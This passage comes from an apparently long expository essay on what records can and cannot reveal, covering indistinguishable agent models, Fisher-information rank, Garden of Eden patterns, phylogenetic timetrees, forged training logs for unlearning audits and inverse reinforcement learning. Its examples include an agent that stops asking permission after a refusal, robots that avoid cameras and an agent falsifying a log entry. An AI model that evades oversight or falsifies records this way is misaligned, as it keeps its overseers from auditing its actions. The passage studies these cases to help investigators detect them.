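The missing experiment can be a sequence of actions, and an agent that explores more may still not perform it. In another of their environments, a slot machine with three arms unlocks its maximum reward once the agent plays arm 1 and then arm 2. The recorded agent never plays arm 2. If it played arm 2 half of the time and split the rest evenly between the other arms, it would produce a history that separates the models in one of every eight three-step trials. If it always played arm 2, it would never produce such a history, because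 it would never play arm 1.

These results also show that a general guarantee about learning from old data may not apply to the data at hand. The guarantee for RegORL, a 2023 algorithm that learns such models from existing records, assumes that the agent's policy makes different states of the true model distinguishable. Murjani and Patel calculated that this assumption fails in three of their four toy environments. In the fourth, a maze in which the agent never moves, it holds only because the agent reaches a single state at each step, so there is no other state to distinguish it from. The two candidate models are still equivalent there relative to the policy.

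### Exchanging inputs and outputs

Murjani and Patel compare environments and hold the agent fixed. To compare two agents, we can swap the roles, so that what the agent receives is the input and what it does is the output. The environment then takes the place of the policy, because it determines which inputs arise. Murjani and Patel do not make this swap themselves, so their proofs apply only if their conditions still hold after it. Each input has to come before the agent's response to it, and it may depend on anything already in the record but not on hidden facts about the agent. For example, if a supervisor knew which robots avoided cameras and gave them different jobs, the jobs themselves would be evidence, which the search would miss.

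Suppose a company's AI agent deletes old files. One candidate always asks permission before deleting a file. The other asks until someone refuses, and from then on deletes files without asking.

| Input | Agent that always asks | Other agent before a refusal | Other agent after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job | Asks | Asks | Deletes the file |
| Approval | Deletes the file | Deletes the file | Deletes the file |
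| Refusal | Leaves the file | Leaves the file | Leaves the file |

Suppose also that the company's software ends the session after every refusal and the agent retains nothing between sessions. The log might contain thousands of new jobs and hundreds of refusals, but it will never contain a new job after a refusal in the same session, so the two agents are record twins. As in the T-maze, the second agent has been in both of its states, but the log doesn't show how they differ.

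A search that used a single list of all inputs in the log would try "new job" after a refusal and wrongly report that the log can be used to tell the agents apart. Murjani and Patel's basic procedure assumes that the same actions are possible after every history. With actions and inputs exchanged, it assumes that the same inputs are possible after every history, which is often false because what an agent encounters depends on what it has done.

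The paper's appendix fixes this by having the search also track which inputs are possible, which here means tracking whether the session is still open. When the search reaches the second agent's state after a refusal, the session is closed and no input is possible, so it correctly reports that the agents are equivalent on this kind of log. To distinguish them, the company can leave a session open after a refusal and give the agent another job. The fix works only if a finite machine can determine from the history which inputs are possible, and every state of that machine adds to the computation the search requires.

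### Candidates that differ in a number

Some candidates have the same structure and differ only in their numerical parameters. Suppose an inspection robot notices each hazard with probability a, acts on those it notices with probability b, and never acts on the others. The log records only whether the robot acted, which it does with probability ab. A robot with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5 and a robot with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8 both act on 40 percent of hazards, so they are record twins. But if the owner repaired the noticing step by pointing out every hazard, the first robot would act on 50 percent of them and the second on 80 percent.

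Rothenberg's rank condition can detect this problem even if nobody has thought of a particular pair of twins. The information matrix has one row and one column for each parameter, and its entry for parameters i and j is the average of (∂ ln f/∂i) × (∂ ln f/∂j), where f is the probability of a log entry. For the hazard log, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), all divided by ab(1 − ab). The rows are proportional, so the rank is 1 although there are two parameters. Multiplying the matrix by the vector (a, −b) gives zero, so raising a by 1 percent and lowering b by 1 percent should leave the log almost unchanged. If a starts at 0.8 and b at 0.5, their product changes from 0.4 to 0.808 × 0.495, or 0.39996.

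Full rank is enough for local identifiability, according to *Multi-Threshold Sampling* (2026), but the converse needs an extra condition. If the rank is low and is the same at all nearby parameter values, the parameters are not locally identifiable. There is then a continuous set of twins. For the robots, this set is the curve ab = 0.4, where a and b each range from 0.4 to 1. Without the extra condition, the rank can be low even when the parameters are locally identifiable. For example, if a log entry follows a normal distribution with mean θ³ and variance 1, the information about θ is 9θ⁴. This is zero at θ = 0, but no other value of θ gives the same distribution.

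Full rank can be misleading too, because the test is local. *Cramér-Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation* (2017) notes that the matrix can be nonsingular even when the data determine a parameter only up to its sign. Suppose a log records how far a robot swerves near a camera but not in which direction. A robot that swerves half a metre towards the camera and one that swerves half a metre away leave the same entries, but the test finds no problem with either.

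The owner of the inspection robots can separate them by also logging which hazards they notice:

| Log entry | a = 0.8, b = 0.5 | a = 0.5, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the hazard | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Noticed it and acted | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Noticed it and did not act | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The information matrix now has 1/(a(1 − a)) and a/(b(1 − b)) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is nonsingular whenever a and b are strictly between 0 and 1.

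The log need not include every hazard the robot notices. Suppose the robot logs a random half of them. The share of logged hazards it acts on is still b, and dividing the overall rate of 0.4 by b gives a. But if it logs a hazard only when it is about to act, an analyst who assumed random logging would conclude that b is 1 and a is 0.4, whatever the true values. The same problem could affect an investigator who uses an AI agent's reasoning text to find out what it noticed, because the agent may be more likely to mention a problem it intends to act on.

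### How often the best guess is wrong

For candidates that differ only slightly, we can calculate how often even the best method of analysis would pick the wrong one. Let P and Q be the distributions over records under the two candidates. Their *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of records A:

TV = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ × the sum over all records x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

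It is 0 for record twins and 1 if no record is possible under both candidates.

A method that always gives the same answer for the same record amounts to a choice of a set A, such that the analyst answers "P" if the record is in A and "Q" otherwise. If the two candidates have equal prior probabilities, the average error is

½ × P(not A) + ½ × Q(A) = ½ × [1 − (P(A) − Q(A))]

The average error is smallest when P(A) − Q(A) reaches its maximum, TV, so the least average error is (1 − TV)/2. An analyst achieves it by choosing the candidate under which the record is more probable. Randomising the answer cannot reduce the error further, because the error of a randomised method is an average of the errors of fixed methods.

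Suppose each trial in the T-maze consists of waiting once and then running. The agent sees the same side twice with probability 1 under the cue model and 1/2 under the blind model, so one trial gives a TV of 1/2 and a least error of 1/4. Over k trials, the blind model produces only matching pairs with probability 1/2^k, so TV is 1 − 1/2^k. Ten trials reduce the least error to 1 in 2,048. If the agent always waits, TV is zero after any number of trials and the least error remains 1/2.

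It takes many more entries to separate the earlier pair of candidates that produce a certain entry with probability 0.50 and 0.55. These figures are approximate:

| Number of entries | TV | Least average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 600 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 6,000 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |

For exact twins, one bound on error also holds regardless of prior probabilities. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, consider a system that uses a person's archive to recommend an action to them. The archive has the same distribution in two possible worlds, but a different action is best for the person in each. Any procedure that uses only the archive will choose each action with the same probability in both worlds. Its probabilities of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one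 world it is wrong at least half the time. More entries of the same kind do not change this, but a reliable statement of what the person wants could.

A method can have a low average error and still misclassify every agent with a particular motive. In the building where one robot in five avoids cameras and the rest save battery, an analyst who always answers "battery-saver" is right 80 percent of the time without opening the log, but wrong about every camera-avoider. Evaluations of methods for inferring motives from logs should therefore report the error rate for each motive separately.

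### Unlisted candidates and estimated probabilities

The search for a missing experiment requires two candidates that someone has already written down. Murjani and Patel leave open how to decide whether the data identify one model within a class whose members nobody has listed.

The method also requires a finite set of possible observations, which for an agent are its outputs. A language model's replies are too varied to list, so an investigator would sort them into categories such as "asks" and "deletes". Two agents whose replies always fall into the same categories would count as equivalent even if their wording differed in a way that could tell them apart.

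Another difficulty is that investigators often have to estimate the candidates' probabilities from samples. Two estimates of the same probability nearly always differ slightly, so a search that requires exact equality will almost always report a difference. Murjani and Patel therefore treat two probabilities as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance, τ. Let η be the largest error in the estimates and γ the smallest true gap between candidates that do differ at some pair of states. Estimates of equal probabilities can be up to 2η apart, while the estimated gap at a pair where the candidates differ is at least γ − 2η. The search gives the right verdict if

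2η < τ < γ − 2η

Such a tolerance exists only if η is less than a quarter of γ. In the simulated corridors, γ was 0.5. With 600 trials per candidate, η was between 0.072 and 0.098, and every tolerance tested within the allowed limits gave the right verdict. When the tolerance was too high, the search reported distinguishable candidates as equivalent.

An investigator working from estimates will usually not know γ and will have to decide how small a difference they are willing to miss. The estimates may also be least accurate where the candidates differ. When Murjani and Patel used random actions to collect data in an eight-room corridor, the agent reached the last room, where the candidates differed, in only about one trial in 128. The largest error rose to 0.19, too high for any tolerance to guarantee the right verdict. Rare events cause a similar problem when the investigator has to infer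 from the log which inputs are possible. The search will treat an input too rare to appear in the log as impossible, and may report that two agents are equivalent when a longer log would distinguish them.

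## Reconstructing a past that several histories could have produced

An investigator who wants to know what happened, rather than what an agent would do next, often has only the state a process left behind, such as the files on a disk, the weights of a trained model or the species alive today. A past can become unrecoverable through merging or decay. Histories merge when they lead to exactly the same present state, which makes them record twins. They decay when chance gradually makes each possible present state almost as probable under one history as under another, which makes them near-twins.

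### Histories that merge

John Conway's Game of Life, devised in 1970, runs on a grid of square cells. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours. An empty board therefore stays empty. A board with one live cell also becomes empty at the next step, because that cell has no live neighbours and each cell around it has only one. Someone who sees the empty board cannot tell which board came before it, even though the rules are fully known and involve no chance.

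This merger depends on the surroundings, because with a few other live cells nearby, the single cell might have survived or helped bring another to life. Other patterns merge whatever surrounds them. *The Garden of Eden theorem* (Ceccherini-Silberstein and Coornaert, 2017) calls two patterns on the same finite region *mutually erasable* if exchanging one for the other leaves the next state of the board unchanged, whatever the cells outside the region are. In Life, a 5 × 5 block of dead cells and the same block with a live centre are mutually erasable. The centre can affect only itself and its eight neighbours, and all the cells that influence those nine lie inside the block. A 3 × 3 block would be too small, because two live cells just outside it could combine with the centre to bring a third cell to life.

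Some patterns have no possible past at all. A *Garden of Eden pattern* is one that no earlier board could have produced, so it can occur only in a starting position. A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose each cell in a row takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. The pattern 01001 can never arise:

1. Cell 2 is now 1, so at least two of cells 1, 2 and 3 were 1.
2. Cells 1 and 2 were not both 1, or cell 1 would now be 1. Cells 2 and 3 were not both 1, or cell 3 would now be 1. So cells 1 and 3 were 1 and cell 2 was 0.
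3. Cell 3 is now 0, so cell 4 was 0. Cell 4 is now 0, so cell 5 was 0.
4. Cells 4 and 5 were both 0, so cell 5 would have to be 0 now, but it is 1.

Life and the majority game are both *cellular automata*, grids of cells that all follow the same local rule. By the Garden of Eden theorem, a cellular automaton with finitely many cell states, on a grid of any dimension, has a Garden of Eden pattern exactly when it has two different mutually erasable patterns. Edward Moore, who also proved the limits on experiments with unknown machines, showed in the early 1960s that two such patterns imply a Garden of Eden. John Myhill proved the converse shortly afterwards.

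On a finite board, this is simple counting. If two boards have the same successor, there are fewer successors than boards, so some board has no predecessor. An infinite board needs a more careful count. For Life, take a square of 5n × 5n cells and cut it into n² blocks of 5 × 5. Each block has 2²⁵ possible patterns, but two of them are mutually erasable, so at most 2²⁵ − 1 make a difference to the next step. The whole square then has at most

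(2²⁵ − 1)^(n²)

effectively different contents. These fix the next state of every cell except those on the border, which leaves an inner square with 2^((5n − 2)²) conceivable patterns. The loss from merging grows with the area of the square, whereas the border grows only with its side. When n is large enough, there are more conceivable patterns than effectively different contents, so some pattern has no predecessor. This crude count needs a square about 2.3 billion cells wide. In practice far smaller ones exist, and in 2016 Steven Eker found a Garden of Eden pattern in Life that fits into 8 × 12 cells.

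Myhill's half of the theorem reverses the counting argument. If some pattern can never arise, a large square has fewer possible successors than starting contents, so two different starting contents with the same surroundings must produce the same successor.

If a board contains a Garden of Eden pattern, which no earlier board could have led to, someone must have set the board up that way. Similarly, a log entry that no run of the software could have produced is evidence that someone changed the log or that the investigator misunderstands how the software works.

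Sometimes a little extra evidence is enough to recover everything lost to merging. Suppose each cell in an endless row becomes 1 if it differs from the cell to its right and 0 if it doesn't. A row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both become all 0s. Every row has exactly two predecessors, which differ in every cell, so knowing one cell's previous value is enough to compute the rest from the present row. After 20 steps, about a million (2²⁰) starting rows are possible, but recording one cell's value at each earlier step would identify the right one. A game without merging would need no such record, and in Life a record of one cell would usually reveal little about distant parts of the board.

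### Histories that decay

Now consider a switch that is either on or off and flips with probability 0.1 at every step. Let p be its probability of being on. After one step, this becomes 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. If we follow one switch that started on and another that started off, each step therefore multiplies the gap between their probabilities by 0.8. After t steps, the gap is 0.8^t:

| Steps | On now, if it started on | On now, if it started off | Gap | Likelihood ratio if the switch is on |
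|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.80 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.64 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.11 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.0115 | 1.02 |

The gap is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so an analyst who starts from even odds and sees the switch after 20 steps will be wrong at least 49.4 percent of the time. Watching the switch for longer does not help, because its later positions depend on the start only through its position at step 20. The analyst could expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 by observing about 11,000 independent switches that all started in the same position.

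The gap never quite reaches zero here. If the switch flipped with probability 0.5, however, the first step would multiply the gap by zero, making the two histories indistinguishable.

The switch is a *Markov process*, meaning that its next state depends on the past only through the present one. *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015) explains that as two distributions evolve under any such process, the relative information between them never increases. Relative information is the average evidence, in nats, that one observation gives for the true distribution over the other.

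Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, apply results of this kind to the evolutionary past. They use *mutual information*, which is zero when past and present are independent, to measure how much we can learn about the past from the present. It falls towards zero exponentially fast as the time between past and present grows, provided that the process is Markov (its next state depends only on its current one), the chances of moving between states stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the process does not cycle with a fixed period.

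Whether evolution meets these conditions depends on the case. Sober and Steel use a model of a population in which each member has trait A or trait B. At each moment, one member copies itself and one dies. Without mutation, one trait eventually takes over and stays, so some states can no longer lead to others, and the present remains informative about the past forever. Suppose all 100 members of a population now have A, and a biologist wants to know whether all 100 or only five had it in the distant past. If the trait spread by chance alone, the likelihood ratio is 100/5, or 20 to 1 in favour of all 100, however long ago that was.

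Under natural selection the ratio is (1 − c¹⁰⁰)/(1 − c⁵), where c is below 1 if selection favours A and above 1 if it works against A. At c = 0.9 the ratio is about 2.4, because a useful trait had a good chance of spreading from five members to all. At c = 1.1 it is about 22,600, because a harmful trait would almost never have spread that far. Sober and Steel connect this with Darwin's remark that adaptive traits are almost useless for classifying species. Whales and fish both have fins because fins help in swimming, so the similarity is weak evidence of common ancestry.

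The same reasoning applies to a trained AI system. If training strongly rewards politeness, the trained model's politeness is weak evidence about what the model was like before training.

Branching counteracts decay because each descendant lineage carries separate evidence about the ancestor. Living species can therefore contain more information about an ancient ancestor with many descendants than about a recent one with few. In a two-state process like the switch, if every lineage splits in two at every step, the descendants together retain some information indefinitely when 2 × (1 − 2p)² is above 1, where p is now the probability of a flip. This value is 1.28 at p = 0.1, so the information persists, but 0.72 at p = 0.2, so it fades despite the doubling.

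### One tree of living species, many histories

Biologists use DNA to estimate when the ancestors of living species split from each other, and draw the results as a *timetree*, a family tree with dates. Because most extinct groups left few fossils, thousands of studies have used these trees to estimate how often species split in two (the speciation rate, λ) and how often they die out (the extinction rate, μ). In 2020, Louca and Pennell proved in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories* that infinitely many histories of these two rates would produce any given tree of living species with the same probability. Their proof covers models in which the rates vary over time but are the same for all lineages at any moment.

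The problem arises because extinct lineages are missing from the tree. The tree depends on the rates only through the *pulled speciation rate*, which is λ multiplied by the probability that a lineage alive at the time has descendants in the tree. A history with more speciation and more extinction can have the same product. To construct a twin, we can choose any extinction rate μ* we like and find the matching speciation rate λ* by solving

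dλ*/dτ = λ* × (r − λ* + μ*)

Here τ is time before the present, and r is the "pulled diversification rate", λ − μ + (1/λ)(dλ/dτ). Every twin has the same r. If the tree includes all living species, the twins must also have the same speciation rate today.

Suppose the original history has a constant speciation rate of 0.1 per million years and no extinction, so r = 0.1. If we set the twin's extinction rate to 0.1 throughout, the solution is λ* = 0.2/(1 + e^(−0.2τ)):

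| Million years ago | Net growth in the original | Speciation in the twin | Extinction in the twin | Net growth in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.196 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.176 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

The number of species is still growing exponentially in the original history but has stopped growing in the twin. A biologist could not determine which history is true, even from a tree of a million living species.

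Louca and Pennell also simulated four histories with the same pulled rate. One contains a mass extinction and another a temporary drop in speciation at about the same time. A third has a mass extinction at a completely different time, and the fourth has none. They then fitted exponentially changing rates to a real tree of 79,874 seed plant species. By altering one coefficient, they obtained a history with the opposite trends that fit the tree equally well. Biologists can estimate the pulled rates from a large enough tree and, if they know what share of living species it includes, the speciation rate today. If they also know the extinction rate from another source, only one history fits the tree.

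Morlon, Hartig and Robin replied the same year in *Prior hypotheses or regularization allow inference of diversification histories from extant timetrees*. They developed the reply in *Studying speciation and extinction dynamics from phylogenies* (2022), accepting the proof but disputing how much it matters in practice. They argue that biologists compare a few hypotheses they have reason to consider, such as that speciation slows as a group fills the available niches, rather than searching through every possible curve. Such a short list usually includes only one candidate from each equivalence class. If several histories still fit equally well, they argue, biologists can prefer the simplest. They also object that the pulled rates are hard to interpret biologically.

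A short list of hypotheses makes the rates identifiable, but the estimates may still be wrong. Louca and Pennell point out that fitting a restricted family of curves selects the curve closest to the true history's equivalence class, which need not be the closest to the true history itself. Morlon and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the hypotheses they start with, and they leave open whether the best-supported hypothesis is usually the nearest to the truth. Preferring the simplest history can also mislead. In the example above, it would probably favour the history without extinction, although most species that ever lived are extinct. A biologist would rule that history out using fossils, not the tree.

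In later work, *Reading tree leaves*, Rannala and Yang (2025) report that the rates are not identifiable if they can be any continuous functions of time, but are identifiable if they are constant or follow a polynomial within each of a series of periods. These theorems are of limited practical help, because step functions with many short steps can approximate both histories in the table as closely as we like. A biologist would need an enormous tree to tell the two approximations apart. According to Morlon and colleagues, a typical tree of a few hundred species supports only a few parameters.

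Fossils are more promising because they are evidence of the lineages the tree leaves out. Models that combine fossils with trees are identifiable when the rates are constant, even if nobody knows what share of living species the tree includes. In 2022, Morlon and colleagues still considered it an open question when such models are identifiable if the rates vary.

### Indistinguishable spacetimes

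In general relativity, the record can be incomplete even if nothing in it has decayed. No signal travels faster than light, so an observer can know at most what is in their past light cone, the region from which signals could have reached them. David Malament conjectured in 1977, and J. B. Manchak proved in 2009, that nearly every spacetime has a twin with a different global structure in which each observer from the original has a counterpart with an identical past light cone. *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) explains that Manchak builds the twin by joining copies of light cones from the original spacetime until they cover everything that any of its observers could see. The twin also obeys the same local laws, so testing those laws more carefully would not show observers which spacetime they are in.

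The exception, according to *Determinism and general relativity* (2020), is a spacetime that an observer could survey completely from one point. All such spacetimes contain paths that could lead a traveller back to their own past.

John Norton, who doubts that evidence underdetermines every theory, takes this case seriously. *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) reports his conclusion that we cannot justify preferring "reasonable" spacetimes to artificial-looking ones that fit the same observations. The theorem still has little effect on working cosmologists. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) notes that their current disputes about underdetermination concern other questions. Cosmologists assume that the regions they cannot see resemble those they can. This may well be right, but no observation of the visible region can establish it.

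### Can different training data give the same weights?

A company may have to show which data it used to train a model. For example, someone may ask it to delete their data under a legal "right to be forgotten", which can also mean removing the data's influence on the model. The rigorous way to do this is to retrain the model without the data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) points out that because retraining is expensive, companies are tempted to keep the existing model and forge a training history in which the data never appeared.

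Most models learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training software takes a small batch of data, computes the gradient (how the model's error changes with each weight) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In the basic version, the batch affects the weights only through its gradient, so two batches with the same gradient produce the same new weights.

A simple model predicts y as wx, where w is its only weight, and has an error of (wx − y)². The gradient is 2x(wx − y). If w is 1, the data point x = 1, y = 3 has a gradient of 2 × 1 × (1 − 3) = −4, and the point x = 2, y = 3 has a gradient of 2 × 2 × (2 − 3) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, either point changes w to 1.4. If two runs start with different points from this pair and then use the same data, their weights remain identical, so nobody can tell from the final weight which point was used. When w is 1, the point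 x = 2, y = 2 has a gradient of zero, so training on it doesn't change w, and nobody can tell from the weight that it was used.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi and colleagues study models that could have come from more than one dataset. They say a model could have come from a dataset if there is a valid training log, meaning a sequence of batches and saved weights that leads to the final weights under the update rule. A forger takes the true log and replaces each batch containing the deleted data with a batch without that data that gives nearly the same update. If an auditor accepts both logs, the model could have come from either dataset. They conclude that a company cannot demonstrate unlearning by pointing to the weights, and that auditors need to examine the procedure that produced them.

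When auditors recompute a training step, they have to tolerate small differences, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. *zkUnlearner* (2025) therefore distinguishes *exact forgery*, where the two gradients are identical, from *approximate forgery*, where they differ by less than a small amount ε. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that Baluta and colleagues re-examined the training logs from the earlier work and found that existing techniques could not forge them exactly. The paper also finds that existing approximate forgeries leave errors large enough for an auditor to detect.

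These findings are compatible. Thudi and colleagues show that different training histories can be indistinguishable to an auditor with a loose tolerance. Baluta and colleagues show that known forging methods fail when the auditor allows no error, but they don't rule out exact twins, which do exist for the model with one weight. For a large model, the forger has to match millions or billions of numbers at once, and the replacement batch must also look like real data, so an image can't have pixels with impossible values.

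Research from 2025 suggests that two histories are unlikely to leave identical records by accident, but someone could still forge a match deliberately. *The Measure of Deception* finds that a randomly drawn data point almost never works as a forgery. This is good evidence against coincidence and against forgers who sample at random, but weaker evidence against forgers who search cleverly. The finding also suggests testing whether the batches in a log have the statistical distribution that honest sampling would produce. *zkUnlearner* still treats approximate forgery as a threat and proposes a cryptographic scheme meant to resist it.

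A company can make forgery harder by depositing a fingerprint of every batch with an outside party during training. Forgers usually start after someone has requested a deletion, when a replacement batch would not match the fingerprint already deposited. An investigator who has only the final weights cannot use these checks, because there are no intermediate steps to recompute.

### How common are lost pasts?

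Philosophers of science disagree about how often past events become impossible to reconstruct. David Lewis argued in 1979 that events typically leave a great many traces, and that small sets of these traces are each enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that the event happened. Carol Cleland used this idea to explain why historical science succeeds. The asteroid that struck the Earth 66 million years ago left a crater, a worldwide layer of iridium and deformed grains of quartz. A geologist needs to find only some of these traces to infer the impact, so erasing the evidence would mean removing all of them.

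Derek Turner and Elliott Sober emphasise that natural processes also destroy information. Turner's best-known example was the colour of dinosaurs, since skin and feathers rarely fossilise and no other trace of colour seemed to remain. In 2010, palaeontologists identified the remains of pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers and used them to infer the colours of a few species. Turner's example was therefore partly wrong, but his general point still holds, because no such feathers are available for most dinosaurs.

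Lewis's argument, if it is right, shows that the traces exist somewhere in the full physical state of the world. They may include faint light that left the Earth long ago, which no investigator can collect. Sober and Steel agree that the whole past could in principle be inferred if the laws were deterministic and never led from two different states to the same one, and if someone knew the present precisely enough. Real records are much coarser. Abundant traces are also not logically necessary. In Conway's Game of Life, a single live cell on an empty board dies without leaving any.

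The results on decay are mathematically true of any process that meets certain conditions, but whether a real process meets them is an empirical question. The results also concern one chain of causes at a time, so a trace lost in one place may still have copies elsewhere. Sober and Steel doubt that fossils can simply replace the lost information. A fossil may come from a relative rather than an ancestor, it usually preserves only hard parts, and it decays too.

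Neither side has shown how often past events become impossible to reconstruct. Cleland can point to many successful reconstructions, but nobody can count the events that left no trace, so they are missing from any tally of failures. Turner and Sober can describe how information about the past disappears, which doesn't establish what share of past events has been lost.

Computers make it easy to copy a file and also to erase information completely, since setting a memory cell to 0 gives the same result whether the cell held 0 or 1. In the Hugging Face incident, the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, but resets had permanently erased some passages. More copies would have protected those passages, but ten backups of a log entry contain no more information about what happened than the original did. If an agent falsified the entry before it was backed up,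 all ten backups are false too.

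## Inferring values from choices when the agent is assumed to be rational

An investigator who knows what an agent did may still want to know what it values. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the software searches for the policy that collects the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formally introduced the inverse problem and described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

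The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, a Markov process whose next state depends on the present state and the agent's action. The agent receives a reward at each step and maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor. This section assumes that the investigator knows how the agent turns rewards into choices, and everything else except the rewards themselves. The problem is harder when the agent's rationality is unknown.

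### Zero reward and changes of scale

A policy is optimal if, in every state, following it is worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then following it. Each alternative action gives one linear inequality in the rewards. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 20 inequalities, and every reward function that satisfies them all fits the behaviour. Watching the same policy for longer adds no new inequalities.

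A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then worth the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best, and neither does adding a constant to every step of a process that never ends. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these ambiguities "representational" and argue that the last two are only a choice of units, like dollars or cents. They call an ambiguity "experimental" if the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would lead to different choices in some other environment.

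Zero reward is easier to dismiss if we specify how an indifferent agent chooses. If it tosses a coin, like the third robot in the earlier example, ten "north" entries are strong evidence against zero reward. But an indifferent agent with a habit of going north would leave the same record as the battery-saver.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent's best behavior unchanged only if the agent cannot affect how long it collects reward. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 per step until it delivers its parcel, at which point the task ends. If we add 1 to the reward at every step, the robot gains 0.9 per step until it delivers the parcel, so its best choice may be never to deliver it.

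### Potential shaping

A less obvious change also preserves the best policy. Choose any function F that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for going from state s to state s′ with

r′ = r + γF(s′) − F(s)

This is *potential shaping*. Over the first n steps, the added terms sum to

[γF(s₁) − F(s₀)] + γ[γF(s₂) − F(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γF(sₙ) − F(sₙ₋₁)]

γF(s₁) cancels with −γF(s₁), γ²F(s₂) cancels with −γ²F(s₂), and so on, which leaves γⁿF(sₙ) − F(s₀). With finitely many states F is bounded, so γⁿF(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The total therefore changes by −F(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If a run can end, F has to be zero in the final state for this to hold.

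Suppose a robot earns 10 for going from the lift to an office and nothing for going from the post room to the lift, with γ = 0.9. If we set F to 5 at the lift and 0 elsewhere, the robot earns 4.5 for reaching the lift and 5 for going on to the office. The whole trip from the post room is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The robot loses 5 whenever it leaves the lift, so it gains nothing by going back and forth, and no trip would show which reward function it has. An analyst who recovered the second one might still report that the robot values reaching the lift.

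### Two rewards that agree at one discount factor

Shaping depends on the discount factor γ, so two rewards that lead to the same choices at one value of γ can lead to different choices at another. Suppose an agent in room A can enter room B or room C but can never leave either one.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering B | 1 | 10 |
| Each later step in B | 1 | 0 |
| Entering C | 6 | 6 |
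| Each later step in C | 0 | 0 |
| Total value of B at γ = 0.9 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | 10 |
| Choice at γ = 0.9 | B | B |
| Total value of B at γ = 0.5 | 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 | 10 |
| Choice at γ = 0.5 | C | B |

At γ = 0.9, shaping with F = 10 in room B and 0 elsewhere turns reward 1 into reward 2. Entering B gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and each later step gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. An agent that sometimes errs would still choose B equally often under both rewards, because it compares 10 with 6 in either case. The better choice differs between the two rewards only when γ is below 5/6, where B is worth less than 6 under reward 1.

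An agent's discount factor can change while its values stay the same. If the agent learns that each later step will happen only with probability 5/9, because someone may switch it off, it will value a reward one step away at 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 times the same reward now, assuming it assigns zero value to being switched off. An investigator who had inferred reward 2 from its earlier behaviour would wrongly expect it to keep choosing B.

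Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the problem is general. Their theorem covers noisily rational agents in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps and the agent's choices can affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. If two ways of discounting differ in how much weight they give the next step relative to the present one, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour as the original under the first way of discounting but different behaviour under the second.

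The theorem also covers *hyperbolic* discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). Research suggests that this describes people better than a constant discount factor. In an example from the same paper, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit of exercising, a step later, is 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Once at the gym, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and leaves without exercising. An investigator who assumed a constant discount factor would have to conclude that the agent likes paying for memberships.

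### What each kind of data identifies

How precisely an investigator can identify the reward function depends on what they observe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked this out for unlimited data from a single known environment in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their noisily rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β is known and a larger β means fewer mistakes.

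| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisily rational choice probabilities | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same F in every starting state, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
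| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

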